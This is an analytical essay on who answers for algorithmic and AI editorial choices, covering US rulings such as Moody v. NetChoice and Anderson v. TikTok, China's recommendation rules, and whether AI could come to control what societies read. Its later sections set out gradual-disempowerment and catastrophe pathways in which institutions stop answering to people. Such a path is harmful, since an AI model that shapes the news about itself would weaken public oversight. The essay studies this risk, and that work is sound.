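In the United States, most disputes about feeds involve two rules. One is the First Amendment, which stops the government from restricting speech. It doesn't bind private companies, so a user can't use it against Facebook for removing her posts. But Facebook can use it against a state that orders the company to keep them up.

The main sentence of Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, quoted in Mondaq's *Can An Algorithm Commit A Tort?*, prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Congress was reacting to a New York decision that had treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of its users' posts because it moderated its message boards. Under that decision, a company could protect itself by not moderating. Section 230 allowed companies to moderate without becoming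 liable for what they missed.

A company's legal immunity for what its users post doesn't cover the company's own words. A feed is harder to classify, because users write the posts but the company's software decides who sees them.

### Whether an AI's removal expresses anybody's choice

In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed Florida and Texas laws that limited how large platforms could moderate and arrange posts. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't considered everything the laws covered. But the majority also explained that a platform makes expressive choices when it applies its own guidelines to decide what its feed shows and in what order. The First Amendment protects those choices as it protects a newspaper editor's, and a state may not override them to achieve a balance of views it prefers.

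The majority expressly did not rule on algorithms that respond only to user behavior, without regard to any content standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, wrote a separate opinion on this question and described three cases.

1. People decide to remove posts supporting a certain candidate and build an algorithm to find and delete them. The First Amendment protects this even if no person looks at the individual posts, because the software carries out a human choice.
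2. An algorithm shows each user whatever it predicts she will like. Barrett thought the answer might be different here.
3. The owners hand control to an AI tool and tell it to remove "hateful" content, and a language model works out what that means. Barrett asked whether a human being had then made an expressive choice at all.

According to Reason (2025), Justices Alito, Thomas and Gorsuch similarly questioned whether decisions by AI are as expressive as human ones when even the programmers don't really understand why the AI made them.

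Meta's language models seem closest to Barrett's first case, because people still write the rules. The more a company lets the model decide what a word like "hateful" means, the closer it gets to the third case. The company would then have trouble telling a court who made the choice it wants protected. Barrett didn't answer her question, and the Court hasn't answered it since.

TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that AI text deserves protection whether or not it has a human speaker, because readers have a right to receive information. This would benefit readers by limiting government censorship of AI. It wouldn't entitle them to anything from the company providing the AI, however, because the right applies only against the government.

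Lawyers also disagree about how many feeds fall under the exception for algorithms that only follow users' behaviour. In *TikTok After Moody*, Zhao proposes asking whether the system uses any features of the videos themselves, such as their subject. On this view, a system that uses only records of who watched and liked what does not reflect any preference of its designers. TikTok fits that description if the allegations in Illinois's lawsuit are true. The legal scholar Jack Balkin objects that people programmed the system to maximise engagement, which is a human goal too. Evelyn Douek and Genevieve Lakier think hardly any real algorithm would qualify for the exception.

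X's published code supports Douek and Lakier, because somebody at X chose to boost little-known authors and to add a filter for Brazil's elections.

### How TikTok's recommendations became its own speech

In December 2021, ten-year-old Nylah Anderson died after copying a video of the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. TikTok's algorithm had put the video on her For You page. Her mother sued, and a lower court dismissed the case under Section 230 because other users had made the videos.

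In *Anderson v. TikTok, Inc.* (2024), the Third Circuit revived a lawsuit over TikTok's recommendation. The court reasoned that *Moody* treats a curated feed as the platform's own expression, and that Section 230 protects a platform only from claims about information that somebody else provided. Because the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, Section 230 didn't block the lawsuit.

The ruling only allowed the lawsuit to continue; it did not find TikTok liable. TikTok had conceded that its algorithm, as the complaint described it, was like those in *Moody*, so the judges didn't have to consider other kinds of algorithm. They also left open how they would have ruled if Nylah had searched for the video herself. McBrien (2024), in *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning*, agrees with the outcome but doubts the court's reasoning.

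The Third Circuit quoted a complaint by Justice Clarence Thomas that platforms take full responsibility for their websites when this gives them constitutional protection, and disclaim it when it could make them liable. In July 2025, the New York Appellate Division, Fourth Department, accepted both arguments in *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc*, a combination the majority itself called "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose". The court dismissed claims over a mass shooting in Buffalo on the ground that either Section 230 or the First Amendment would protect the platforms' algorithms.

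The two arguments contradict each other less than Thomas suggests. A newspaper's choice of readers' letters is protected speech, but somebody libelled in a letter can still sue the newspaper. Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996 with message boards in mind, removes that liability for websites. A platform can therefore admit that it chose a post and still be immune. This is legally consistent, but it lets platforms choose what people see without having to answer for those choices.

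The Third Circuit's answer also has a drawback. If ranking by editorial standards makes a feed the company's own speech, a company might try to avoid liability by ranking only on clicks, hoping that the feed would then not count as its speech. A platform that demoted dangerous videos could be worse off in court than one that ignored what its videos contained. That looks a lot like the incentive Congress tried to remove after the Prodigy case.

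### American rulings of 2025 and 2026

Other appeals courts still treat ranking as publishing. In the Fourth Circuit's *M.P. v. Meta Platforms Inc* (2025), the child of a man murdered in the 2015 Charleston church shooting argued that Facebook's recommendations had helped to radicalise the killer, Dylann Roof. Goldman's *Section 230 Still Works in the Fourth Circuit (For Now)* reports that the court compared sorting posts to choosing stories for a newspaper's front page. The judges wrote that Facebook had "chosen to automate much of its editorial decision-making", but held that the decisions were still editorial and that Section 230 still barred the claims.

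Walker (2026) points out in *Algorithmic Armor* that such early dismissals keep plaintiffs from obtaining evidence that the defendant holds. The plaintiff never reached discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side must hand over evidence, so she couldn't find out what data Facebook had collected about Roof or whether its software had steered him towards extremist groups. Without this information, she couldn't prove that the software had contributed to the murder.

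The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, weakened this protection in August 2026 by ruling that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Masnick and Beadon, in *section 230*, collect criticism of the ruling, including the objection that the statute was valuable mainly because it ended baseless lawsuits as early as possible. That objection is legitimate, because a small forum may not survive two years of litigation that it would eventually win. It is also legitimate to worry that courts will never learn how ranking systems work if they dismiss every case at the outset.

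Plaintiffs have had more success attacking the design of a service than the posts on it. In April 2026 the highest court of Massachusetts ruled unanimously that Section 230 didn't protect Meta from claims that it had designed Instagram to make children use it compulsively and had misled the public about its safety. According to Mondaq's *Commonwealth v. Meta*, no other state high court had considered the question on a full record and ruled unanimously against a platform. Goldman (2026), in *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230*, criticises the judges for analysing "publisher" at length but ignoring "speaker", which appears two words later in the statute.

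Juries have also sided with plaintiffs. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury held Meta liable for $375 million after finding that Instagram had recommended the accounts of potential child abusers to minors. A day later, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for defective design in a case about a young woman's mental health. Plaintiffs in such cases challenge a company's policy, so they don't have to establish why one user saw one post. But their claims concern compulsive use and child safety, so they would not help an adult whose feed has stopped showing her local news.

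In August 2026, federal judge Edward Davila refused to block a California law that restricts personalised feeds for minors. He described the feeds as a mirror that shows users their own perceived interests, and so rejected the platforms' First Amendment argument at this early stage. Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts*, which discusses the case, predicted that platforms would gain protection as speakers wherever they lost it under Section 230, but the ruling calls that trade-off into question.

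A mirror is a poor comparison for a feed, at least on X. X can reorder the same user's feed by changing the weight it gives replies, and in the experiment there by Gauthier and colleagues, the algorithm changed whom people followed. If courts accept the comparison, they may conclude that users chose the contents of their own feeds, in which case only the user would be responsible for a bad feed.

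In the newest major ruling, on 23 November 2026, New York's highest court voted four to three to uphold the dismissal of the Buffalo lawsuits, without deciding who chooses what users see. For Meta, Google, Reddit and Snap, it relied on causation, finding that the plaintiffs hadn't adequately alleged that the murder of ten people was a foreseeable result of how the companies had designed their platforms. Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, notes that the majority limited its conclusion to cases where the design allegedly harmed the killer and not the plaintiffs themselves.

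John Elmore, a lawyer for several of the families, replied in WXXI News' *Appeals court upholds dismissal of social media claims* (2026) that the killer might then have a case if he could prove his addiction, but the people he shot would not. Judges have a reason to limit liability, because almost anything a person reads might contribute to what he later does. But allowing claims by users and not by the people their actions harm would exclude many of those affected by automated editorial decisions. Wolf River's customers read the false summary, but Wolf River lost the contracts, and it can sue only because Google's own software wrote the words.

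### China's duties to promote and to suppress

China has the most direct rules on who is responsible for an algorithm's editorial decisions. Its Provisions on the Administration of Algorithmic Recommendation in Internet Information Services took effect on 1 March 2022. The country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued them with three other state bodies. The provisions make the provider of a recommendation service primarily responsible for the safety of its algorithms and set out what its feed should contain.

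A provider must uphold what the provisions call mainstream values and spread "positive energy", an official phrase for content that supports the social and political order. It must show this content in the most prominent places, such as the opening screen, lists of trending topics and pop-up messages. It must also make sure that staff can intervene manually. If it discovers illegal information, it must stop the spread, keep records and report to the authorities. It may not recommend news from sources outside the state's approved list. In American terms, the state makes much of the expressive choice and requires the company to carry it out.

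In China, services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must register their algorithms with the regulator within ten working days of launch and submit a self-assessment. Older rules, from 2017, require every online news service to have a chief editor with overall responsibility for its content and to give the regulator that person's name. Officials who object to what a feed showed can therefore identify the company responsible and, for news, the person. Neither the EU nor the United States requires anything quite like this.

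ByteDance, which later became known abroad for TikTok, was held accountable in this way before the provisions existed. In April 2018 regulators permanently shut down its joke-sharing app Neihan Duanzi. The company's founder, Zhang Yiming, publicly apologised for a product that had departed from socialist core values, and promised to increase the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. He explained himself, the authorities judged him and the consequences were severe, so all of Bovens's conditions were met. But the forum was the state, and the app's users, many of whom were upset to lose it, had no part in the judgement.

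The provisions do give users some rights. Providers must publish the basic principles of their algorithms, let users turn off personalised recommendations and delete the labels attached to them, and answer complaints within a stated time. On paper, this is more than federal law gives an American. But users can't challenge the standard itself. If a city government tells a platform to stop showing articles about the bus depot, the platform is accountable to the city for obeying. A passenger who complains may get a prompt reply, but she has no independent regulator to turn to and no free press to ask who gave the order. A provider risks much more punishment for letting through something the state dislikes than for suppressing something the public needed to know, so we should expect it to suppress too much.

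### What a reader still cannot demand

None of the three systems entitles a reader to know why she saw one story and not another. In the EU, a platform that removes a post gives its reasons to the person who posted it. If Facebook wrongly removes the passenger's call to protest, she gets an explanation, but her neighbours, who would have come, don't learn that the post was removed. They can complain to a regulator about a breach of the DSA and seek compensation for a loss it caused them, but first they would have to find out about a post they never saw and then put a value on what they lost by missing it.

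Readers of a false story don't have a general right to a correction either. Someone the story defames can often sue, but someone who merely believed it usually can't. Platforms could often reach these readers, because they know which accounts they showed a post to. The DSA doesn't require them to do so, though it places a similar duty on online marketplaces. When a marketplace learns that a trader has sold an illegal product through its site, it must inform everyone who bought it in the past six months, if it has their contact details.

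## Is autonomous AI control over information far-fetched?

These gaps in the law would matter less if automated editorial decisions stayed rare, or if people kept making the important ones. Many people expect one or the other, and think it far-fetched that AI could come to control what a society reads. They usually rely on at least one of three claims.

1. AI can't do editorial work without help.
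2. Newspapers, platforms and governments won't let it, even if it can.
3. A person will still have to answer for the results, even if they do.

Control here means that AI systems make most of the choices about what people read, without a person approving each one. The systems don't need aims of their own. By this standard, software took over distribution on the large platforms years ago. The shift is at an earlier stage for writing, correcting and removing content, and it is less certain that software will take over those tasks too.

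### Whether agents can edit without help

Ezra Eeman, strategy director at the Dutch public broadcaster NPO, leads the AI programme of the publishers' association WAN-IFRA. In March 2026 he called real autonomy in newsrooms "still very much an illusion", as Gupta (2026) reported in *AI at work*. He said AI systems pursue narrow goals well but struggle with context and broader editorial judgement. Tools meant to save journalists time have often added steps, because someone has to prompt them and check their output. Eeman wants publishers to use AI at scale, so he has no obvious motive to understate what it can do.

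Even so, RuntimeWire has since published hundreds of articles that nobody approved, and an established newspaper is trying something similar. The Reuters Institute's *Nordic AI in Media Summit 2026* (2026) describes VG X, an app from the Norwegian newspaper *Verdens Gang* (VG). It replaces articles with short summaries that AI updates around the clock with almost no human involvement. But the software groups and condenses articles and videos that VG has already produced. Agents can evidently handle editorial work that starts from existing text. The claim that they can't do it unaided is literally false, but Eeman's claim that they can't yet do it reliably is much stronger.

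Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, distinguished two kinds of agent that get 70 per cent of their tasks right in a July 2026 talk to a machine learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026). One always succeeds on the same 70 per cent, while the other has a 30 per cent chance of failing on any task. The usual tests give both the same score. If an agent always reads council notices correctly but always gets court reports wrong, a local newspaper can trust it with the notices, but the newspaper can't leave an agent that fails at random unsupervised on any task.

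Narayanan's team also measured whether agents cope with small changes in their surroundings, whether they can tell when they have failed, and how much damage their failures do. Over about 24 months, models from three leading companies became much more accurate, but their reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points. Narayanan concludes that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: it is general-purpose, it works automatically, and it is used where the stakes are high. Redazione Zero fits this rule fairly well, because its general-purpose models publish without human approval but its owner keeps them away from crime, courts and medical advice.

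### How much agents can finish, and how often

Agents are improving quickly at other kinds of work. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern". According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the term means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

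OpenAI's researchers use agents to write code and run experiments, often running several at once. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the agents produce more than three days of research for every day of human work. Help Net Security reports that all categories of the company's research activity have grown since the start of the year. OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

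METR measures AI progress by how long a task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on the time the task takes a human. Its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that for software tasks this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At an 80% success rate, the tasks were only about a fifth as long.

No editor would publish an agent's work unread if half of it were wrong, so it helps to estimate how long a task the agent can complete more reliably. Suppose an agent completes 24-hour tasks half the time and is equally likely to fail in any minute of work. Its chance of completing a task of *t* hours is then 0.5 to the power of *t*/24.

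| Required success rate | Longest task the agent can take on |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24 hours |
| 80% | 7.7 hours |
| 99% | 21 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2 minutes |

This is probably too generous, since the task length that the models METR tested could handle fell more between 50 and 80 per cent reliability than the formula predicts. At 99 per cent reliability, a site that publishes 21 articles a day would still make a serious error about every five days. But the limits would rise with every doubling, and at METR's rate the 21 minutes would become four hours in about two years, long enough for much routine news writing.

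### Why coding is only a partial guide to editing

That calculation assumes AI improves as fast at editorial work as at software work, and there are good reasons to doubt that. A program either passes its tests or fails, so developers can train a model on millions of automatically scored attempts. Narayanan observes that AI remains much better at tasks with verifiable results than at tasks without a clear test. Some editorial tasks are verifiable too. Software can check a quotation against a transcript, or a reported vote against the council's minutes, and agents should keep getting better at both.

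No test establishes whether the bus depot story should have led the front page instead of the footballer story, and two good editors may disagree about it for years. A company that wants to train a model to make such choices needs a measurable substitute for editors' judgement, and clicks are the easiest one to collect. The model may then become very good at predicting clicks, and the company may describe this skill as news judgement.

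Editors also work with people who want to mislead them. A council's press officer might try to hide an error, which is not a problem programmers have with a compiler. Users soon report a missing function in a program, but readers seldom report a missing story, so developers get little data to train a model on.

However, AI can take over an editor's job without good judgement, because it only has to be good enough for whoever decides to use it. Ranking software took over the distribution of posts long before any machine could explain what the posts were about.

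### The case that institutions will keep control

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best case for expecting people to stay in charge. They accept that AI may change society as much as electricity did, but expect the change to take decades, because a new method has to become a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations have to reorganise around it. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they redesigned the whole factory. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity's benefits still hardly showed in productivity figures.

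Figures for AI use can mislead in the same way. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but this use accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that almost a year after ChatGPT gained its more capable "thinking" models, fewer than 1 per cent of users used them on any given day.

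Narayanan and Kapoor also think companies have good reasons to keep control. An AI system has to work well on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones, and poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. For example, of four companies developing self-driving cars, Waymo had the strongest reputation for safety and did best, while Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer audits, monitoring, limits on what a system can access, and automatic cut-offs to having a person approve every decision. They expect that the person would end up approving decisions without checking them, or that the company would lose to a less careful competitor.

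Some news organisations behave as this account predicts. Opy Morales, who directs AI strategy at the Spanish-language news site Infobae, told Aspen Digital that its AI never publishes directly and that a human editor reviews every output. Aspen Digital also notes that the industry has no common standard for overseeing agents, so another publisher can choose differently.

The argument is weakest for information, as Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede. They contrast social media with cars. People can usually tell what failed in a car crash, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once, but it is very hard to trace harm to a social media feed. TikTok's success pushed its rivals to rely more on recommendations, market forces didn't correct the problem, and regulators were slow. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some future uses of AI to resemble transport and others social media. Automated news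 selection is plainly more like social media.

Slow adoption also protects readers less than it protects workers. A law firm can't benefit from AI until hundreds of lawyers change how they work. But users don't have to learn anything when Google puts an AI summary above its search results, or when Meta hands most of the work in some kinds of moderation to language models within a year. One company can change what billions of people see by deciding to change its own system.

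*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, objects that they conclude too quickly from AI's gradual effects that it is continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is fair against anyone who takes slow early effects as proof that later ones will be harmless. But in the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor describe their view as a prescription as well as a prediction. They think people can keep control if they work at it, so their view is no reason to dismiss the danger. A review in the law journal Jotwell likewise finds that their argument doesn't count against laws on present harms such as misinformation.

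They also say they are more likely to be wrong if AI starts improving itself. Narayanan still expects barriers outside the laboratory, such as regulation and unwritten knowledge, to slow its effects. If OpenAI meets its target for an automated researcher, this part of their view could be tested within two years.

### What Harari gets right about editors

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Nexus* (2024) that AI has already taken control of information. He says that editors once had enormous political power (Lenin and Mussolini both edited newspapers before they ruled countries) and that social media algorithms now do much of their work. Unlike a printing press, which cannot choose which book to print, a recommendation algorithm chooses which posts millions of people see.

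His main example is Myanmar, where Facebook's feed spread hatred of the Rohingya minority in 2016 and 2017, before and during the army's campaign of killing and expulsion. People wrote the hateful posts, but they also wrote milder ones, and the software promoted whichever got the strongest reactions. Facebook had set the software to increase engagement, and promoting outrage did that well, though nobody at the company had set it to favour hatred.

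This is strong evidence that control over distribution can pass to software without anyone deciding to give it up, but weaker evidence about editorial decisions, since people still wrote what appeared. Saying that the algorithms decide, as Harari does, can also understate the company's responsibility. Its managers chose the algorithms' goal, kept it while civil society groups warned them about Myanmar, and employed very few people who could read Burmese.

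### Facebook's Trending editors and Microsoft's MSN editors

Two large companies have replaced news editors with software in a single step. Facebook used to show a short list of trending news topics beside the feed. Its software detected topics, and contractors with journalistic training chose among them and wrote the descriptions. In May 2016 Gizmodo published accusations by former contractors that their colleagues had kept conservative stories off the list. On 26 August Facebook announced that software would do more of the work, and it dismissed the editors.

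Within three days the list promoted a false story that Fox News had sacked its presenter Megyn Kelly for supporting Hillary Clinton. Facebook removed it and apologised. Human reviewers, whom Facebook had kept to confirm that each topic referred to a real event, had accepted the story because enough articles mentioned it. They had replaced editors who could ask whether a story was true, and they mainly checked whether it was widespread. A current language model might well have noticed that Fox had not announced any such sacking.

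Facebook's motive matters as much as the error. Critics were attacking the company for its editors' judgement, and replacing them with software let it present the list as a neutral record of what people were discussing. Nothing in Narayanan and Kapoor's account would have prevented this, because they expect companies to keep people in charge to avoid blame, and Facebook removed people for much the same reason.

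Microsoft also gave software the job of selecting stories for its news site MSN. In May 2020 dozens of contracted editors in the United States and Britain learned that they would lose their jobs as a result. Before the last of them had left, the software illustrated an article about the singer Jade Thirlwall's experience of racism with a photograph of her bandmate Leigh-Anne Pinnock, who is also of mixed race. According to *The Guardian*, Microsoft told the remaining staff to watch for the newspaper's report on the mistake and delete it if the software published it on MSN.

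In October 2023 a Microsoft system placed an AI-generated poll beside a *Guardian* article about a young woman's death, inviting readers to guess whether the cause was murder, accident or suicide. Some readers blamed *The Guardian*, and one demanded that its journalists lose their jobs. Microsoft withdrew such polls from news articles after the publisher complained.

These errors did not lead either company to restore the old arrangement. Facebook closed the Trending list in 2018. In 2019 it hired journalists again to choose the top stories in a separate news section, which it closed in the United States in 2024. So a company can return to human editors, but it can also decide it doesn't need to offer news.

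### When a check pays for itself

Publishers face competition as well as embarrassment. Gard Steiro, VG's editor-in-chief, told the Copenhagen summit that if his newspaper didn't change, it would leave so much of AI's potential unused that any start-up could overtake it. Ingram calculates that running RuntimeWire for a day costs about what one human reporter earns in several hours. A publisher must weigh these incentives against lawsuits, lost readers and the occasional disastrous mistake.

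A simple calculation shows how these pressures interact. A human check saves the publisher money only if it costs less than this:

serious errors per article × share of errors the editor catches × cost of one error to the publisher

In the following invented cases, a check costs €10 and the editor catches half the errors.

| | Serious errors | Cost of an error to the publisher | Average saving per check | Does the check pay? |
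|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small site that nobody sues | 1 in 250 articles | €500 | €1 | No |
| National newspaper | 1 in 250 | €20,000 | €40 | Yes |
| The same newspaper with a better model | 1 in 2,500 | €20,000 | €4 | No |
| Better model and higher damages | 1 in 2,500 | €60,000 | €12 | Yes |

The newspaper in the third row isn't careless. Its software makes a tenth as many errors, so readers are better served and paying an editor to find the remaining errors no longer makes financial sense. Here the sceptics' two strongest points work against each other. If people stay in control because models are unreliable, better models will weaken that control unless the cost of an error also rises.

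The relevant cost of an error here is the cost to the publisher, which is close to zero for many editorial decisions. A feed that never shows people the depot story harms them, but nobody will sue. We should therefore expect automation to go furthest in ranking and selection and to come last where a named person can claim damages, which is roughly the present pattern. Rare disasters can also cost far more than the average suggests, but a company with €100,000 in assets has little financial reason to care whether an error costs €100,000 or €10 million, because it can't pay more than it has.

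Audience demand might restrain publishers even where the law doesn't. In the Reuters Institute's surveys, people tend to be sceptical of AI in journalism, and Nicholas Diakopoulos doubts that agent-written sites have much of an audience. He may be right about sites that readers have to seek out, but people don't choose an AI newsroom when they open a feed or read a search summary. Shuwei Fang of Harvard, who spoke at the Copenhagen summit, expects publishers increasingly to serve software agents that collect news on people's behalf. If those agents use a site, it could influence what people read even if no person visits it.

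Some institutions have let AI do editorial work, so the evidence does not support the claim that institutions won't allow it. Others refuse, and the difference seems to depend a good deal on who bears the consequences of mistakes.

### Whether somebody will still have to answer

Most automated decisions have a responsible party. OpenAI ran the agents on DseWiki, Google controls its overviews, and Merket signs his articles. The philosophers who deny a responsibility gap are right that a machine's unpredictability doesn't excuse whoever switched it on.

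Narayanan adds a practical reason to expect people to remain accountable. He says AI has sped up writing code but not the work before and after it, which includes understanding the code well enough to be accountable for releasing it. He compares the programmer of the future to a crane operator, who stays in control while the machine does the heavy lifting.

The crane comparison works when a person checks one article at a time. A crane operator watches a single load, but the person nominally in charge of a feed oversees billions of choices and sees almost none of them. Narayanan, the leading sceptic of runaway AI, warns of a "dependence spiral", in which people use AI for work they haven't mastered and lose the skill they had. He also calls automated peer review a trap, because it would give AI systems control over the direction of research. Peer reviewers help decide what gets published,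 so he is worried about handing over an editorial decision.

Being answerable in principle is also little use to someone who can't get an answer. MJ Rathbun's operator was answerable for the attack on Shambaugh but has never given a name. Sherman still doesn't know who at Acutus decided to contact his clients. People in such cases remain morally answerable, but holding them to account in practice requires somebody with the power to make them respond. The most alarming argument about AI is that this power may disappear.

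### From lost accountability to catastrophe

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without any machine rebelling. People influence institutions by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because institutions need them. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, a company needs workers, and a newspaper needs journalists and readers. If AI can do the work, institutions need people less and can ignore them with less harm to themselves. Institutions that still rely on people are then at a competitive disadvantage. Changes in the economy, culture and politics reinforce one another until people can't recover the influence they have lost.

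The Politico arbitration shows how a company's need for human workers supports accountability. Politico needed its journalists' work, so it signed a contract with them, and they used that contract to force the company to answer for its AI summaries. A publisher with eight agents and no staff would not have had that dispute, because agents don't join unions. They are also unlikely to tell a reporter from another newspaper what the owner ordered.

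Oil states are the nearest historical parallel. A government funded mainly by oil needs less from its taxpayers, and such governments tend to be less democratic, although political scientists disagree about whether oil is the cause. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. So institutions can stay accountable to people they depend on less, at least if the habit and the laws are already in place.

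The path from the cases of 2025 and 2026 to a catastrophe has five links, with very different amounts of evidence behind them.

| Link | Evidence | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems make most choices about what people see | Observed for feeds; partly observed for moderation, summaries and articles | Costs for errors; readers who can leave |
| Those affected can't find out why or get a decision reversed | Observed in many cases, though not all | Records, appeals, known operators |
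| Institutions need staff and readers less and stop answering to them | Argued, with a few early signs | Contracts and legal duties that don't depend on being needed |
| Society fails to notice or correct its large mistakes | Argued | Independent reporting; several separate sources of news |
| The failure becomes permanent and catastrophic | Speculative | Elections, courts and people able to switch systems off |

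A false article is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself. The danger is in the fourth link, because societies survive many bad decisions by finding out about them. Harari stresses the importance of such self-correcting mechanisms, including courts, science and a free press. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that the company's technology must be democratically governed, which requires an informed public debate. If the models under debate also choose and summarise the news about themselves, the public will depend on them for the information it needs to control them. Ordinary errors and commercial incentives could distort this news enough to do harm, though nothing in the cases suggests that a model has slanted it to protect itself.

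Differences in judgement about the last three links lead to much larger differences in the conclusion. If each link has a 30 per cent chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, the chance of all three holding is 2.7 per cent. If each has a 60 per cent chance, it is nearly 22 per cent. Nobody has the data to establish either figure, which is partly why informed people disagree sharply about catastrophe while agreeing about most of what has happened so far.

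*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technical progress. The later links seem to need that assumption, because institutions won't stop depending on people while AI can do only part of the work. The first two links don't need it, because the systems of 2026 can already take over many editorial decisions and leave the people affected without an answer.

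In other accounts of AI catastrophe, news plays little part. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes many separate AI systems whose combined effects weaken a society until some critical event triggers a catastrophe. In its example, AI displaces workers, who then can't afford basic necessities. Lost accountability over information wouldn't cause this, but it would make it more dangerous, because people would find it harder to see the displacement coming or to organise against it.

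Narayanan and Kapoor include a polluted information ecosystem, a declining free press and democratic backsliding among the systemic risks of AI. They regard these as extremely serious but unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. Narayanan would dislike the world Kulveit and colleagues describe as much as they would. In his talk, he calls a future in which AI owns and runs companies dystopian, even if the AI behaves as its makers intended. He disagrees with them mainly about whether competition will force people into such a world, and he thinks law and politics can prevent it.

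Both sides therefore want people to act on how society uses AI, not only on how laboratories build it, and to find out early if people are losing control. One sign they could look for is a shrinking supply of editors. Facebook could hire journalists again in 2019 because newsrooms had trained them. If newsrooms stop training beginners, a company or country that wants human editors again in 2040 may find few people who can do the job.
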